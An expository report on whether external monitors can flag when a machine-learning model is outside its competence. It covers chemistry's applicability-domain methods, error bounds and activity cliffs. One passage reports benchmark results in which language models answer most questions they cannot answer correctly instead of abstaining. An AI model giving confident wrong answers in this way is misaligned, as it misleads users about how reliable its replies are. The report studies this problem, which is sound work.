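# Can an external monitor tell when an AI model is outside its competence?

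## The question and the terms it needs

An external monitor is a separate program that judges whether a machine-learning model's answer is reliable without examining the model's internal workings, so it can be built by someone who neither built the model nor has access to its internals. Many such monitors compute their own description of each new input and measure how far it lies from the examples the model was trained on. This approach assumes that models do worst on the inputs least like their training examples. Chemists have studied that assumption for more than twenty years, because they use statistical models to predict the properties of untested molecules. Researchers in computer vision, driving, materials science and language modelling face the same problem.

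Suppose a chemist wants to know how poisonous a new compound is to fish. The chemist types the structure into a toxicity model, which returns 3.2 milligrams per litre as the concentration that would kill half the fish. The model learned only from pesticides, and the new compound resembles none of them. Yet the figure has the same units and number of decimals as the figure for a well-studied pesticide. The model is in effect a long formula that computes an output from any set of numbers describing a molecule.

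The output may also look ordinary. In *Confidently Uncertain*, Salz, Cordero Solano and colleagues (2026) built a model of how long chemicals last in soil, using measurements on 867 pesticides and their breakdown products. The model overestimated short half-lives and underestimated very long ones, and its predictions tended towards the average of its data, about 16 days. European rules class a substance as persistent in soil when its half-life exceeds 120 days, so the model can predict an ordinary half-life for a chemical that is in fact persistent. This model reports an uncertainty with each prediction, but many models give only the prediction.

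Some tools include their own warnings. *ToxiVerse*, a web platform for toxicity prediction, shows beside each prediction the most similar compound in the model's training data and how similar it is. It also flags molecules outside the model's applicability domain, the region in which a model predicts with a given reliability. This is a simple external monitor, since it compares the molecule with the training data without inspecting the model. Whether such a flag identifies wrong predictions is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires a few terms.

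### Training, testing and representation

A training set is the collection of examples a model learns from. Each example pairs an input, such as a molecule, with a label, which is the correct answer, such as the molecule's half-life measured in a laboratory. Training adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the labels. A test set is made up of other labelled examples that the developers keep out of training. If the label is a number, the model's error is the difference between its output and the label; if the label is a category, the output is either right or wrong. Salz and colleagues divided their compounds into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Their best model's typical error was 0.79 on a logarithmic scale, so its predictions were commonly off by a factor of about six.

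Test error measures how a model performs on inputs like those in the test set, but the inputs that matter in use may be different. *ToxLens* (2026), which presents another toxicity model, points out that scores are too high when the training set contains close relatives of the test molecules, and that the compounds people want to screen may resemble neither set. *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* gives the same warning about models with high internal scores.

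A model that does not change can also become less accurate as the world changes. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports that the error rate of a model of Telegram data rose from 0.13 in January to 0.35 in the later months of the year. A Reddit model's error rate rose from 0.15 in 2019 to 0.35 in 2023. Labels for new inputs aren't available at the time of use, so a monitor has to work without them. The study's monitor did, and its score tracked the true error fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit (1 means that two quantities rise and fall in the same order). These correlations compare whole periods, and detecting a period of higher error is easier than identifying which current answers are wrong.

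A representation is the list of numbers by which a model or a monitor describes an input. Salz and colleagues tried two main kinds for molecules. A fingerprint is a string of ones and zeros, each recording whether the molecule contains some fragment. One common fingerprint checks for 166 predefined fragments, and another has 2,048 positions. A descriptor is a measured or calculated property on a continuous scale. How far a molecule is from the training data depends on the representation used. For example, *Odor-Sight* is a model that predicts whether a molecule has a smell. Whole-molecule fingerprints placed the cancer drug imatinib far from the model's training set, but an atom-by-atom comparison in the model's own internal representation placed it close.

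### Competence

A model's competence is the set of inputs on which its expected error stays below a stated limit. For a model f, a measure of error L and a limit ε, it is the set

C = { x : E[ L(f(x), y) | x ] < ε }

where x is an input, y is the true answer and E stands for the average. The average is there because one input can have several true answers. The soil data contain 6,309 half-lives for 867 compounds, as many as 59 for a single compound, and they differ with the soil and the laboratory. Even a perfect model would miss most of them by a little. A factual question with one fixed answer is a less comfortable case, since a given reply to it is just right or wrong. There the average has to run over a group of questions that look alike to whoever is judging, which means that a monitor with a cruder description of the inputs can only estimate a cruder version of the model's competence.

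Someone has to choose the limit. A user of the soil model who can accept a tenfold error may count a typical compound as inside its competence, while a user who needs the half-life to within a factor of three may not. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) make this point about driving in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. A network that predicts a steering angle is always slightly off, so an engineer has to decide how large an error counts as a failure.

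Competence also depends on the task. If the task is only to say whether a compound's half-life exceeds 120 days, a prediction of 5 days gives the right answer for a compound with a half-life of 30 days, even though it is off by a factor of six. A prediction of 110 days is much closer for a compound with a half-life of 125 days, but it gives the wrong answer. Competence is specific to each model, too, even when several models are trained on the same data. Salz and colleagues trained different kinds of model on different representations of the same compounds, and the models accounted for 11% to 32% of the variation in half-lives.

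None of this refers to how unusual the input is. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a study of software that plans a vehicle's path, describes competence monitoring as judging the reliability of predictions in real time. It closely links this to detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, because neural networks tend to do worse on them. But Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Heuristics* that a model can fail on a familiar molecule and succeed on a strange one.

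### What a monitor may see

Monitors differ in the evidence available to them. Most of the examples below come from the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, which covers software that interprets data from cameras and other sensors.

- The input alone. A program can check a camera image for water droplets or bad lighting before the model receives it.
- The training data. A monitor can look up the nearest training example, as ToxiVerse does. It can also use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them; when it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike the old ones.
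- The model's outputs. These include the probability a classifier attaches to its answer, and patterns over time, such as a pedestrian who appears and disappears in successive frames of a video.
- Other models trained on the same data. Where they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.
- A record of past errors. One monitor learned from earlier occasions on which a self-driving car had handed back control, and used them to predict the next.
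- The internals, meaning the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer.

In this report, a monitor is external if it does not use the model's internals, whatever other evidence it uses. An input-only monitor is an external monitor that sees the input, and perhaps the training data, but not the model's answer. Ferreira and colleagues instead call a monitor internal when it is part of the model itself, so a separate program that reads the model's activations is external by their definition but not by ours. They also list a second sensor as a source of evidence, which is not available in chemistry or language. For example, a laser scanner can give a different position for an object than the camera does.

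Real monitors often combine several of these. Jeliazkova and colleagues attached one such monitor to more than 100 existing models of toxicity and other chemical properties. It needs the model's predictions, the structures of the molecules, and a set of molecules with known answers to measure the model's errors. Anyone who has those can run the monitor without retraining the model or having its parameters.

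### AUROC and coverage

Tests of monitors often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, a monitor might give two wrong answers risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

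AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks answers but does not set the threshold for accepting them. Once a threshold is chosen, coverage is the share of inputs on which the monitor accepts the model's answer. If a model answers 100 questions and the monitor accepts 80 of the answers, 8 of them wrong, coverage is 80% and the error rate among accepted answers is 8/80, or 10%. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to language models that may decline to answer, and stresses that accuracy and coverage must be read together. A monitor that rejects nearly everything can easily have few or no errors among the answers it accepts.

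The test of Odor-Sight shows how the two numbers can diverge. Its monitor reads one of the model's hidden layers, so it is not external, but the same calculations apply to any monitor. The model made 41 mistakes on 420 test compounds, and the monitor's score ranked mistakes above correct answers with an AUROC of 0.738. At the cutoff the developers chose, the monitor accepted 380 compounds, a coverage of 90.5%. These included 35 of the 41 mistakes, so the error rate among accepted compounds was 9.2%, only slightly below the 9.8% without a monitor. The error rate among rejected compounds was 15%, but that figure is based on only six mistakes in 40 compounds.

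A stricter monitor reduces coverage, the share of cases for which the user gets a usable prediction. *QSAR models for reproductive toxicity and endocrine disruption in regulatory use*, a 2008 screening study, set aside every prediction that came with a software warning. Its three models of reproductive toxicity then covered between 43% and 56% of a list of 57,014 industrial chemicals.

Jeliazkova and colleagues use "coverage" in a second sense, which is standard in their branch of statistics. Their method gives a range for each molecule instead of a single value, and coverage is the share of molecules whose true value falls inside its range. A method can have 90% coverage in this sense without rejecting any molecules.

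### Reasons to judge from outside

The simplest reason is that many models are closed. *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a page by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists that OpenAI model as proprietary. Customers can send it text or images but get only text back, so they can't use a monitor that needs the model's activations.

Another reason to use an external monitor is its independence from the model. Ferreira and colleagues stress that a neural network can be wrong with high confidence, so its own confidence score cannot serve as a warning without further work. Whatever distorts the network's answer may also distort its confidence, but a separate monitor need not share the fault. Safety engineers can also build a monitor after the model is finished, whereas several common ways of getting a network to estimate its own uncertainty require changes to the network and slow it down, as *What Did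 I Learn?* notes.

But Ferreira and colleagues call the monitor's independence from the model double-edged, because it is hard to foresee where a particular model will fail without examining that model. They think monitoring the inputs works well when the conditions of use are clearly defined and the model is reliably right within them. That is a demanding requirement, because someone must already have established where the model is competent. A monitor can also introduce its own errors. Two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so an autoencoder may classify an image as familiar even though the model handles it badly.

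Then there are models that answer when they ought to abstain. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its smaller sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, did so on 55%. The figures come from a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed around this behaviour. Its original version has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The rate is

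incorrect answers / (incorrect + partially correct + abstentions)

so it leaves out everything the model got right, and 59% is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. The 2025 results show how the two differ. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly, level with Grok 4 for the best score at the time, and had a rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, then, it got 39 right and about 49 wrong, and on only about 12 did it abstain or give a partial answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but had a rate of 26%, so how much a model knows is a poor guide to whether it will hold back. Jackson and colleagues put part of the blame on the usual benchmarks, which give a lucky guess full marks and an honest abstention none.

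## The applicability domain and how its boundary is drawn

Chemists met this problem early because regulators wanted to use predictions in place of laboratory tests. A model that makes such predictions from a molecule's structure is called a QSAR (quantitative structure-activity relationship). REACH, the European Union's law on the safe use of chemicals, in force since 2007, lets companies submit predictions where measurements are missing, provided they can justify the model (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012, *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*). These predictions reduce animal testing and save money, but Sushko (2011), in *Applicability domain of QSAR models*, identifies their unknown reliability as the main obstacle to using them.

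A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether its prediction for a particular compound is right. *Applicability Domain* (Hanser, 2018), a talk on toxicity software, gives the example of a model that is right 83% of the time. Someone screening a million compounds with it can plan for about 170,000 errors, but someone assessing the risk of one compound needs to know whether the model is wrong about that compound.

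The OECD, an organisation of industrialised countries, had already agreed what a model should come with. OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, from November 2004, list five items:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the property the model predicts and the kind of experiment that measures it
2. an unambiguous algorithm
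3. a defined domain of applicability
4. measures of how well the model fits its own data and predicts new data
5. an explanation in terms of mechanism, if possible

According to a note to the third principle, QSARs are simplifications, so each can predict reliably only for some structures, properties and mechanisms. The note left open how to define the domain and recommended further work. OECD published that work in its *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007), and the foreword to OECD (2023) still cited both texts.

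The guidance illustrates the idea with alcohols. Suppose the known narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol fall on a straight line when plotted against molecular weight. Pentanol is inside the domain because it belongs to the same family and its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol and octanol are outside because methanol is lighter than any alcohol in the data and octanol is heavier. The line may well continue to octanol, but the data don't show that it does. In another family, the aldehydes, such a line does break above ten carbon atoms, where the molecules start to act by a different mechanism.

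### Two meanings in one definition

The OECD took its definition of the applicability domain from Netzeva and colleagues (2005), who describe it as "the response and chemical structure space" where a model "makes predictions with a given reliability". Chemical structure is represented by descriptors or fragments, and the response is the property being predicted. For example, a model trained on half-lives of up to 200 days has no data to support a prediction of 1,000 days. A monitor with access only to the model's inputs can't check whether a prediction falls within the range of the training data.

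The definition combines two things, where the training data lie and where the predictions are reliable. Finding the limits of reliability, which the previous section called competence, requires knowledge of the model's errors, while finding where the data lie requires only the training inputs. IUPAC, the chemists' international body, defines the *applicability domain* by reliability alone, as the space in which people consider a model's predictions reliable. But developers usually compute where the training data lie.

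Two examples show the difference. Sushko draws a curve that is almost straight between −1 and 1 and bends away outside that interval. A straight line fits the curve well inside the interval, so the interval is the line's domain. Drawing that boundary requires knowing the curve. The boundary in the alcohol example comes from the molecular weights alone, and it would be in the same place even if the narcotic effects had been random.

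The OECD guidance switches between the two meanings. It bases the domain on the assumption that a model is reliable only within the space of its training data, but also warns that a prediction inside the domain can be unreliable and one outside it reliable. The guidance is concerned with systematic failures, rather than the few bad predictions that the definition allows because "a given reliability" need not be perfect. Esters act on aquatic organisms as narcotics, and adding a halogen atom to a plain hydrocarbon chain doesn't change how it acts. But an ester with a halogen right next to its carbonyl group reacts with large biological molecules and is far more toxic. A monitor that checked only whether the training set contained each fragment would accept this molecule. Conversely, phenols and anilines belong to different chemical classes but act on aquatic organisms in the same way, so one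 model can cover both.

Some documents for regulators don't make this distinction. ACD/Labs' *QMRF Ames Test*, a software company's report on a model that predicts whether chemicals cause mutations, states that a valid model applied to a chemical inside its domain "provides a reliable result". If the domain only maps the data, a chemical can be inside it and still get an unreliable prediction.

In 2016, Hanser and three co-authors proposed splitting the applicability domain into three checks that a user makes in turn: applicability, reliability and decidability.

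Applicability is whether the model can be used for a given molecule at all, and the model's designer sets the limits. The model must support that class of molecule, the molecule's descriptors must fall within the training set's range, and the training set must contain every structural feature of the molecule. If no training molecule had a boronic acid group, for example, the model is not applicable to a molecule with one, and the user makes no prediction. Reliability is how far a single prediction can be trusted, and the user decides how much reliability is enough. The evidence includes how close the nearest training compounds are, how good their measurements were, and how well the model predicted them in tests. Decidability is whether the evidence supports a clear conclusion. If a molecule has plenty of well-measured neighbours but half are toxic and half harmless, the result should be "undecided".

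This helps because it stops users from treating a pass on the designer's check as a judgment of the prediction itself. But applicability and reliability both include measures of where the data lie. Hanser puts the convex hull and the density of the data under applicability, and the distance to the nearest neighbours under reliability. Reliability also includes information about errors, namely the quality of the neighbours' labels and the model's past accuracy on those neighbours.

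Practice is mixed. For example, the QSAR program GUSAR offers three checks under the name "applicability domain", according to documentation published by Way2Drug. Two measure distance to the training data. The third divides the model's error on the query's three nearest training compounds by its error on the whole training set, and places the query outside the domain if the ratio is 1 or more.

### Ranges, hulls and leverage

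*Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) presents a free software library with 11 ready-made boundaries that share a common interface, so a developer can easily replace one with another. Most of them are variations on a few constructions.

The simplest is the range of each descriptor. A query x is inside if, for every descriptor j,

min_j ≤ x_j ≤ max_j

where the minimum and maximum come from the training set. With two descriptors the domain is a rectangle, and with more it is a box. The box ignores correlation. Suppose that in some training set the heavier molecules are also the more fat-soluble ones, so that the points lie along a diagonal. A light but very fat-soluble molecule passes both range checks although it sits in an empty corner of the rectangle. Developers can reduce this problem by first rotating the axes to line up with the directions in which the data vary most.

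The convex hull fits more tightly. It is the smallest convex region that contains all N training points, or

{ λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1 }

so a query is inside if it is a weighted average of training points. The hull cuts off the empty corners of the box but not the empty spaces in the middle. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of training points arranged in a circle, whose hull includes the whole empty disc. The hull also becomes hard to compute as the number of descriptors grows.

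Leverage measures how far a query lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for how widely the data spread in each direction:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here X is a table with one row for each training compound and one column for each of the K descriptors, plus a column of ones for the model's intercept, and x is the query's row in the same format. The leverages of the N training compounds average (K + 1)/N, and the usual limit is three times that, 3(K + 1)/N. Leverage comes from linear regression. If the true relationship is linear and the measurements are equally noisy everywhere, the variance of the fitted value at x is the noise variance multiplied by h, so higher leverage means the training data determine the fitted value less precisely. Sahigara and colleagues note that leverage applies only to regression models.

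The OECD guidance gives the example of a model that predicts a chemical's toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish, from one descriptor, the chemical's tendency to move from water into an oily solvent. With 86 training chemicals, the leverage limit is 3 × 2/86, or 0.07. Six of the training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals exceed it. A training compound with high leverage can be hard to spot as an outlier because it pulls the fitted line towards itself, which makes its error small. The limit is also a convention, and GUSAR instead uses the leverage that 99% of the training compounds fall below.

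### Neighbours, similarity and density

A monitor can also ignore the centre of the data and look only at the query's surroundings. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from the query to its k nearest training compounds, usually as the straight-line distance in descriptor space, and compares it with the normal spacing of the training set. The limit is

D = mean + Zσ

where the mean and the standard deviation σ describe the distances from training compounds to their own k nearest neighbours, and Z is a number the developer picks.

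Some models need a limit like this to work sensibly. *Use of Cell Viability Assay Data Improves the Prediction Accuracy*, a study of which chemicals cause cancer in animals, used models that predict a compound's activity from the known activities of its nearest neighbours. Without a limit, they would do this however far away those neighbours were. Other researchers have applied the same limit to models that work differently, such as the neural network for skin irritation in *Protecting your skin*. That study sets Z to 0.5, as does *Deep Learning-driven research for drug discovery*, a search for malaria drugs, which calls Z arbitrary. *Towards a generalized toxicity prediction model for oxide nanomaterials using integrated data* also uses 0.5 by default.

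Studies that share this formula differ in other parts of the method. The malaria study compares the limit with the distance to the nearest compound, while the nanomaterials study uses the average distance to the k nearest. *SIGMAP*, a tool for predicting how strongly molecules bind to one receptor, computes the mean and standard deviation only from pairs of training compounds that are closer together than the average pair, which lowers the limit. Structural engineers also use the method. *Explainable Machine Learning for Punching Shear and Post-Failure Integrity* (2026) sets the limit at the 95th percentile of the training specimens' own neighbour distances and adds that this is not "a deterministic boundary of physical validity". Sahigara and colleagues looked for firm rules for setting such limits but found none.

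For molecules described by fingerprints, chemists usually measure closeness by Tanimoto similarity:

T = c / (a + b − c)

where a and b are the numbers of fragments in the two molecules and c is the number they share. A query with 40 fragments and a training compound with 50 that share 30 have a similarity of 30/60, or 0.5. Identical fingerprints give 1 and fingerprints with nothing in common give 0. (The OECD guidance describes the denominator as the training compound's fragments alone. That would give 0.6 here, and it would give a perfect 1 to any query that contained all of the training compound's fragments plus a hundred others.) A monitor accepts the query if its most similar training compound, or the average of a few, exceeds some threshold.

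Similarity can also determine whether a method makes a prediction at all. *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models* (Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto, 2018) describes a method by Liu and Wallqvist that averages the measured values of all training molecules within a set Tanimoto distance of the query molecule, giving closer ones more weight. If no training molecule is within that distance, the method makes no prediction.

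Density methods estimate how thickly the training data cover each part of the space. Kernel density estimation places a small hump, the kernel, on every training point and adds the humps up. Schultz and colleagues rescale the result into a dissimilarity score:

d = 1 − KDE(x) / max KDE

where KDE(x) is the summed height at the query and the maximum is the greatest height at any training point. A score of 0 marks the most crowded part of the training data. They use the Epanechnikov kernel, a hump proportional to 1 − u², where u is the distance from the training point divided by a chosen width. It falls to exactly zero at that width, so a query beyond the reach of every training point scores exactly 1. Sahigara and colleagues used a bell-shaped kernel instead, which never quite reaches zero, and set the cutoff at a percentile of the training compounds' own densities.

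A density estimate can follow data of any shape, including separate clusters with gaps between them. The OECD guidance cites Jaworska and colleagues (2005), who argue that this makes density estimates more robust than ranges, distances and leverage. But the guidance adds that density estimates leave less of chemical space inside the domain.

### Five training compounds and two queries

One of these constructions can place a molecule inside the domain while another places it outside. For example, a model might have one descriptor and five training compounds, with descriptor values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15.

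The range is 1 to 15, and with a single descriptor the convex hull is the same interval. For leverage, the mean of the five values is 5 and the squared deviations from it add up to 130, so

h = 0.2 + (x − 5)²/130

and the limit is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2. For the neighbour distance, take one neighbour and Z = 0.5. The first four compounds each have a neighbour at distance 1, and the compound at 15 has its nearest at distance 11. The mean of these five distances is 3 and their standard deviation is 4, so the limit is 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. Now take two queries, at 9.5 and 18.

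| Method | Values accepted | Query at 9.5 | Query at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range or hull | 1 to 15 | inside | outside |
| Leverage, limit 1.2 | −6.4 to 16.4 | inside (0.36) | outside (1.5) |
| Neighbour distance, limit 5 | −4 to 9, and 10 to 20 | outside (5.5) | inside (3) |

With only five compounds, the leverage limit is above 1, a value no training compound can exceed, so the limit is not realistic. This doesn't affect the two verdicts, because the query at 9.5 has lower leverage than the average training compound and the query at 18 has higher leverage than any of them.

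The methods disagree because each makes a different assumption about what can be inferred from a training compound. The range check treats every point between the extremes as equally well supported, so it ignores the gap between 4 and 15. Leverage assumes a straight-line relationship. If the relationship is straight, 9.5 is a good place to predict because there are data on both sides to constrain the line, while at 18 any error in the slope has a larger effect. If the relationship curves somewhere between 4 and 15, no training compound would reveal it, and leverage would not flag the problem. The neighbour distance does not assume a straight line. It requires only one known compound nearby, whether the query lies between known compounds or beyond them all. That compound can be isolated from the others, so the one at 15 is enough to admit the query at 18.

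That compound also sets the limit for the other compounds. Without it, all the neighbour distances equal 1, their standard deviation is 0, and the limit falls from 5 to 1. The neighbour method then accepts values from 0 to 5. Leverage, recalculated for the remaining four compounds, accepts the same interval, and the range check accepts 1 to 4. All three methods now reject both queries, so their disagreement over the queries came entirely from one isolated compound. Changing the formula for the limit has a similar effect. With *SIGMAP*'s formula and all five compounds, the limit is about 2, and the neighbour method rejects 18 as well as 9.5.

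Schultz and colleagues object to ordinary distances because a point near one stray training example can get the same distance as a point near many. Their density score separates the two cases. With a kernel that reaches 4 units in each direction, the query at 9.5 is out of reach of every compound and scores 1. The query at 18 scores 0.88, and even the training compound at 15 scores 0.72, because it has no other compounds nearby. But someone still has to choose the kernel's width (at a width of 2, both queries score 1) and the score at which to stop trusting the model. With a cutoff of 0.95, the query at 18 is inside the domain, but with a cutoff of 0.8 it is outside.

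### Setting the boundary from the model's errors

Schultz and colleagues choose that cutoff by looking at where the model goes wrong. Their models predict properties of materials, such as the strength of steel. They repeatedly split the data, train the model and the density estimate on one part, and compute d for each example in the other. Some splits hold out a whole cluster of similar materials, so that the held-out examples are unlike the training data. They label each held-out example, or group of examples, as inside or outside the domain by a standard that doesn't use d directly. Then they pick the single cutoff on d that best reproduces the labels, balancing the share of accepted examples that are inside the domain against the share of inside examples that it accepts. After that, the check needs only a new material's descriptors, so it is an input-only monitor.

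This keeps the two meanings of the domain apart and then connects them. The score d describes where the data lie, the labels describe where the model is reliable, and the cutoff is only as good as the link between the two. It also forces a decision about what reliable means. Schultz and colleagues think there is no single right answer and try four:

- The material is chemically similar to the training materials, as judged by an expert. A model trained on steels should not apply to polymers.
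- The model's error on the example is smaller than the average distance of the true values from their mean.
- A group of examples with similar d has a typical error smaller than the spread of its true values.
- The errors in such a group match the uncertainties the model reported, more closely than they would for a crude baseline.

The two error standards are lenient, since a model passes by doing better than always guessing the average. A stricter standard moves the boundary. On one artificial data set, lowering the permitted error on single examples to a quarter of its original value moved the cutoff from 1.00 to 0.74. The fourth standard measures the accuracy of the model's uncertainty estimates, so a model can make large errors and still count as inside if it correctly predicts that its errors will be large. Some groups had small errors but badly wrong uncertainties, so they were inside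 by error and outside by uncertainty. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024), which applies the method to models of 33 properties, therefore labels each prediction as inside or outside separately for error and for uncertainty.

Schultz and colleagues also shuffled the labels, so that each input had some other input's answer. This did not change the inputs or the density of the training data, but it left the model with nothing to learn. The model's error was above the limit at all or nearly all values of d, including where the training data was densest.

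## The argument that distance predicts error, premise by premise

When Schultz and colleagues shuffled their labels, every distance stayed the same, but a short distance no longer meant a small error. Closeness to the training data therefore can't make a prediction accurate by itself. The usual argument for relying on it has four premises:

1. Similar inputs have similar true answers.
2. The model is accurate at its training points.
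3. The model's answers change smoothly from one input to the next.
4. The distance that the monitor computes captures the similarity that matters for the answer.

The conclusion is that the model's error grows with distance from the training data. Shuffling removes the similarity between neighbours' true answers, so the argument fails at its first step.

### A ceiling on the error

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If the truth f has the constant L, the true answers for two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Let L̂ be the same limit for the model f̂. Now compare a new input x with a training input xᵢ. One can get from the model's answer at x to the true answer at x by a detour through xᵢ, and the direct route can't be longer than the detour:

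|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f̂(x) − f̂(xᵢ)| + |f̂(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − f(x)|

The model's smoothness limits the first term on the right to L̂·d(x, xᵢ), and the similarity of true answers limits the last to L·d(x, xᵢ). The middle term is the model's error at the training point. Together they give

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f̂(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| + (L + L̂)·d(x, xᵢ)

With a training error of 0.1 and L = L̂ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 at distance 0.2 and at most 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 at distance 2.

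Control engineers use this bound for learned models of machines. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version of it. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) calls a version with L = L̂ "trivial" before deriving tighter ones. The nearest training point may not give the lowest ceiling. If L + L̂ = 1, a training point at distance 0.2 with an error of 0.5 gives a ceiling of 0.7, while one at distance 0.4 with an error of 0.1 gives 0.5. The proof in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) starts from whichever training point makes the sum smallest.

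The bound is only an upper limit on the error, though. Suppose the truth is the line f(x) = 0.5x and the only training point is at x = 0. The model f̂(x) = 0.5x + 0.1 is off by 0.1 at every x. The model f̂(x) = −0.5x − 0.1 is also off by 0.1 at the training point, but at x = 2 it is off by 2.1. The two models have the same constants and the same training error, so the bound is the same for both, even though only the second model's error grows with distance.

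So what follows from the premises is that the largest possible error grows with distance. To conclude that actual errors grow, one has to add that models tend to use up a good part of the room the ceiling leaves them, and only measurements can show that. (In one recent case, Ogbomo, Carman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods*, found that distance marked out riskier regions but did not put individual molecules' errors in order.)

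Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, get a tighter bound by replacing L + L̂ with the Lipschitz constant of the error, f̂ − f. For the two parallel lines above, that constant is 0, so the bound is 0.1 at every distance. They use the bound to plan movements for a robot arm and a small drone, and keep each plan inside a "trusted domain" made up of balls around training points.

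The constant is hard to estimate. Knuth and colleagues take fresh samples of the true behaviour, record the steepest slope among many random pairs, and use the statistics of extremes to estimate the maximum. Their estimate holds only in the domain they sampled, and they note that the constant can be larger outside it. The constant would be most useful to a monitor far from the data, where nobody has true answers to estimate it from. An input-only monitor usually avoids estimating it by ranking inputs by d alone. That ranking matches the ranking of the ceilings only if the constants and the training errors are about the same everywhere.

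### Activity cliffs

Chemists know the premise that similar inputs have similar true answers as the similarity principle, and they have a name for its failures. An activity cliff is a pair of molecules with nearly the same structure and very different potency. Replacing one atom can change how strongly a molecule binds to its target tenfold, a hundredfold or even a thousandfold, according to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*

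In *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022) built MoleculeACE, the main benchmark for testing how cliffs affect models, from public data on 30 protein targets. They counted two molecules as a cliff if their potencies differed at least tenfold and they were at least 90% similar by one of three measures: shared fragments, shared core structure, or similarity of the text strings that encode the molecules. For each target, they grouped similar molecules into clusters, put 80% of each cluster in the training set and the rest in the test set, and trained 24 kinds of model. Test molecules therefore had close relatives in the training set, and a monitor that checked only the nearest neighbour would have had little basis for rejecting them.

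A software bug affected the original split. *Correction to “Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs”* (2023) reports new figures from retrained models, with the same conclusions. In the corrected data, between 9% and 54% of a target's molecules belong to at least one cliff. The typical error on these molecules ranges from 0.58 to 1.74 log units, a factor of about 4 to 55, depending on the target and the method.

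Errors on cliff molecules tended to be larger than errors on the test set as a whole, by up to 0.52 log units. The average gap was much smaller. For support vector machines using fingerprints, the best method on average in the original study, it was 0.08 log units, a factor of 1.2. That comparison understates the effect because the whole test set includes the cliff molecules. If they make up 40% of a test set and have a typical error of 0.78 against 0.70 overall, the typical error on the other molecules is 0.64, and the gap is 0.14 rather than 0.08. These results are compatible with the similarity principle as a rule of thumb, but they show that it has many exceptions and that a short distance to the training data doesn't reveal them.

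The exceptions are a bigger problem for the bound. *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues, 2026) describes a cliff by its slope, the difference in potency divided by the distance between the molecules. If distance is 1 minus similarity, a tenfold difference in potency (one log unit) between molecules that are 90% similar gives a slope of at least 10. L must be at least as large as the steepest slope between any two molecules, so a single cliff like this makes L at least 10 for every molecule. At a distance of 0.5, the bound is then at least 5 log units, a factor of 100,000, which is still true but too loose for a chemist to use.

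A smooth model makes the problem worse near a cliff, because it must give similar predictions for nearby molecules even when their potencies are very different. Suppose two molecules are 0.1 apart and their potencies differ by 2 log units. If the model's predictions can change by at most 5 log units per unit of distance (L̂ = 5), its predictions for the two molecules can differ by at most 0.5. Its two errors must then add up to at least 1.5, so at least one of them is 0.75 or more. This holds even if both molecules are in the training set.

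Later work has looked for cliffs in other properties. In *When Molecular Similarity Works*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) split a large set of small molecules so that test molecules had cliff partners in the training set. Five models predicted three quantum-chemical properties, and their errors were at least 15% higher in the cliff-heavy regions than in the smooth ones. Most test molecules had a fairly similar molecule in the training set, with a median Tanimoto similarity of 0.57 to 0.59 to the nearest one. However, the pairs the study calls cliffs have an average similarity of only about 0.04 to 0.11, so most of them are not near-identical molecules in MoleculeACE's sense. The result is therefore stronger evidence about regions where the property varies a lot than about tiny structural changes.

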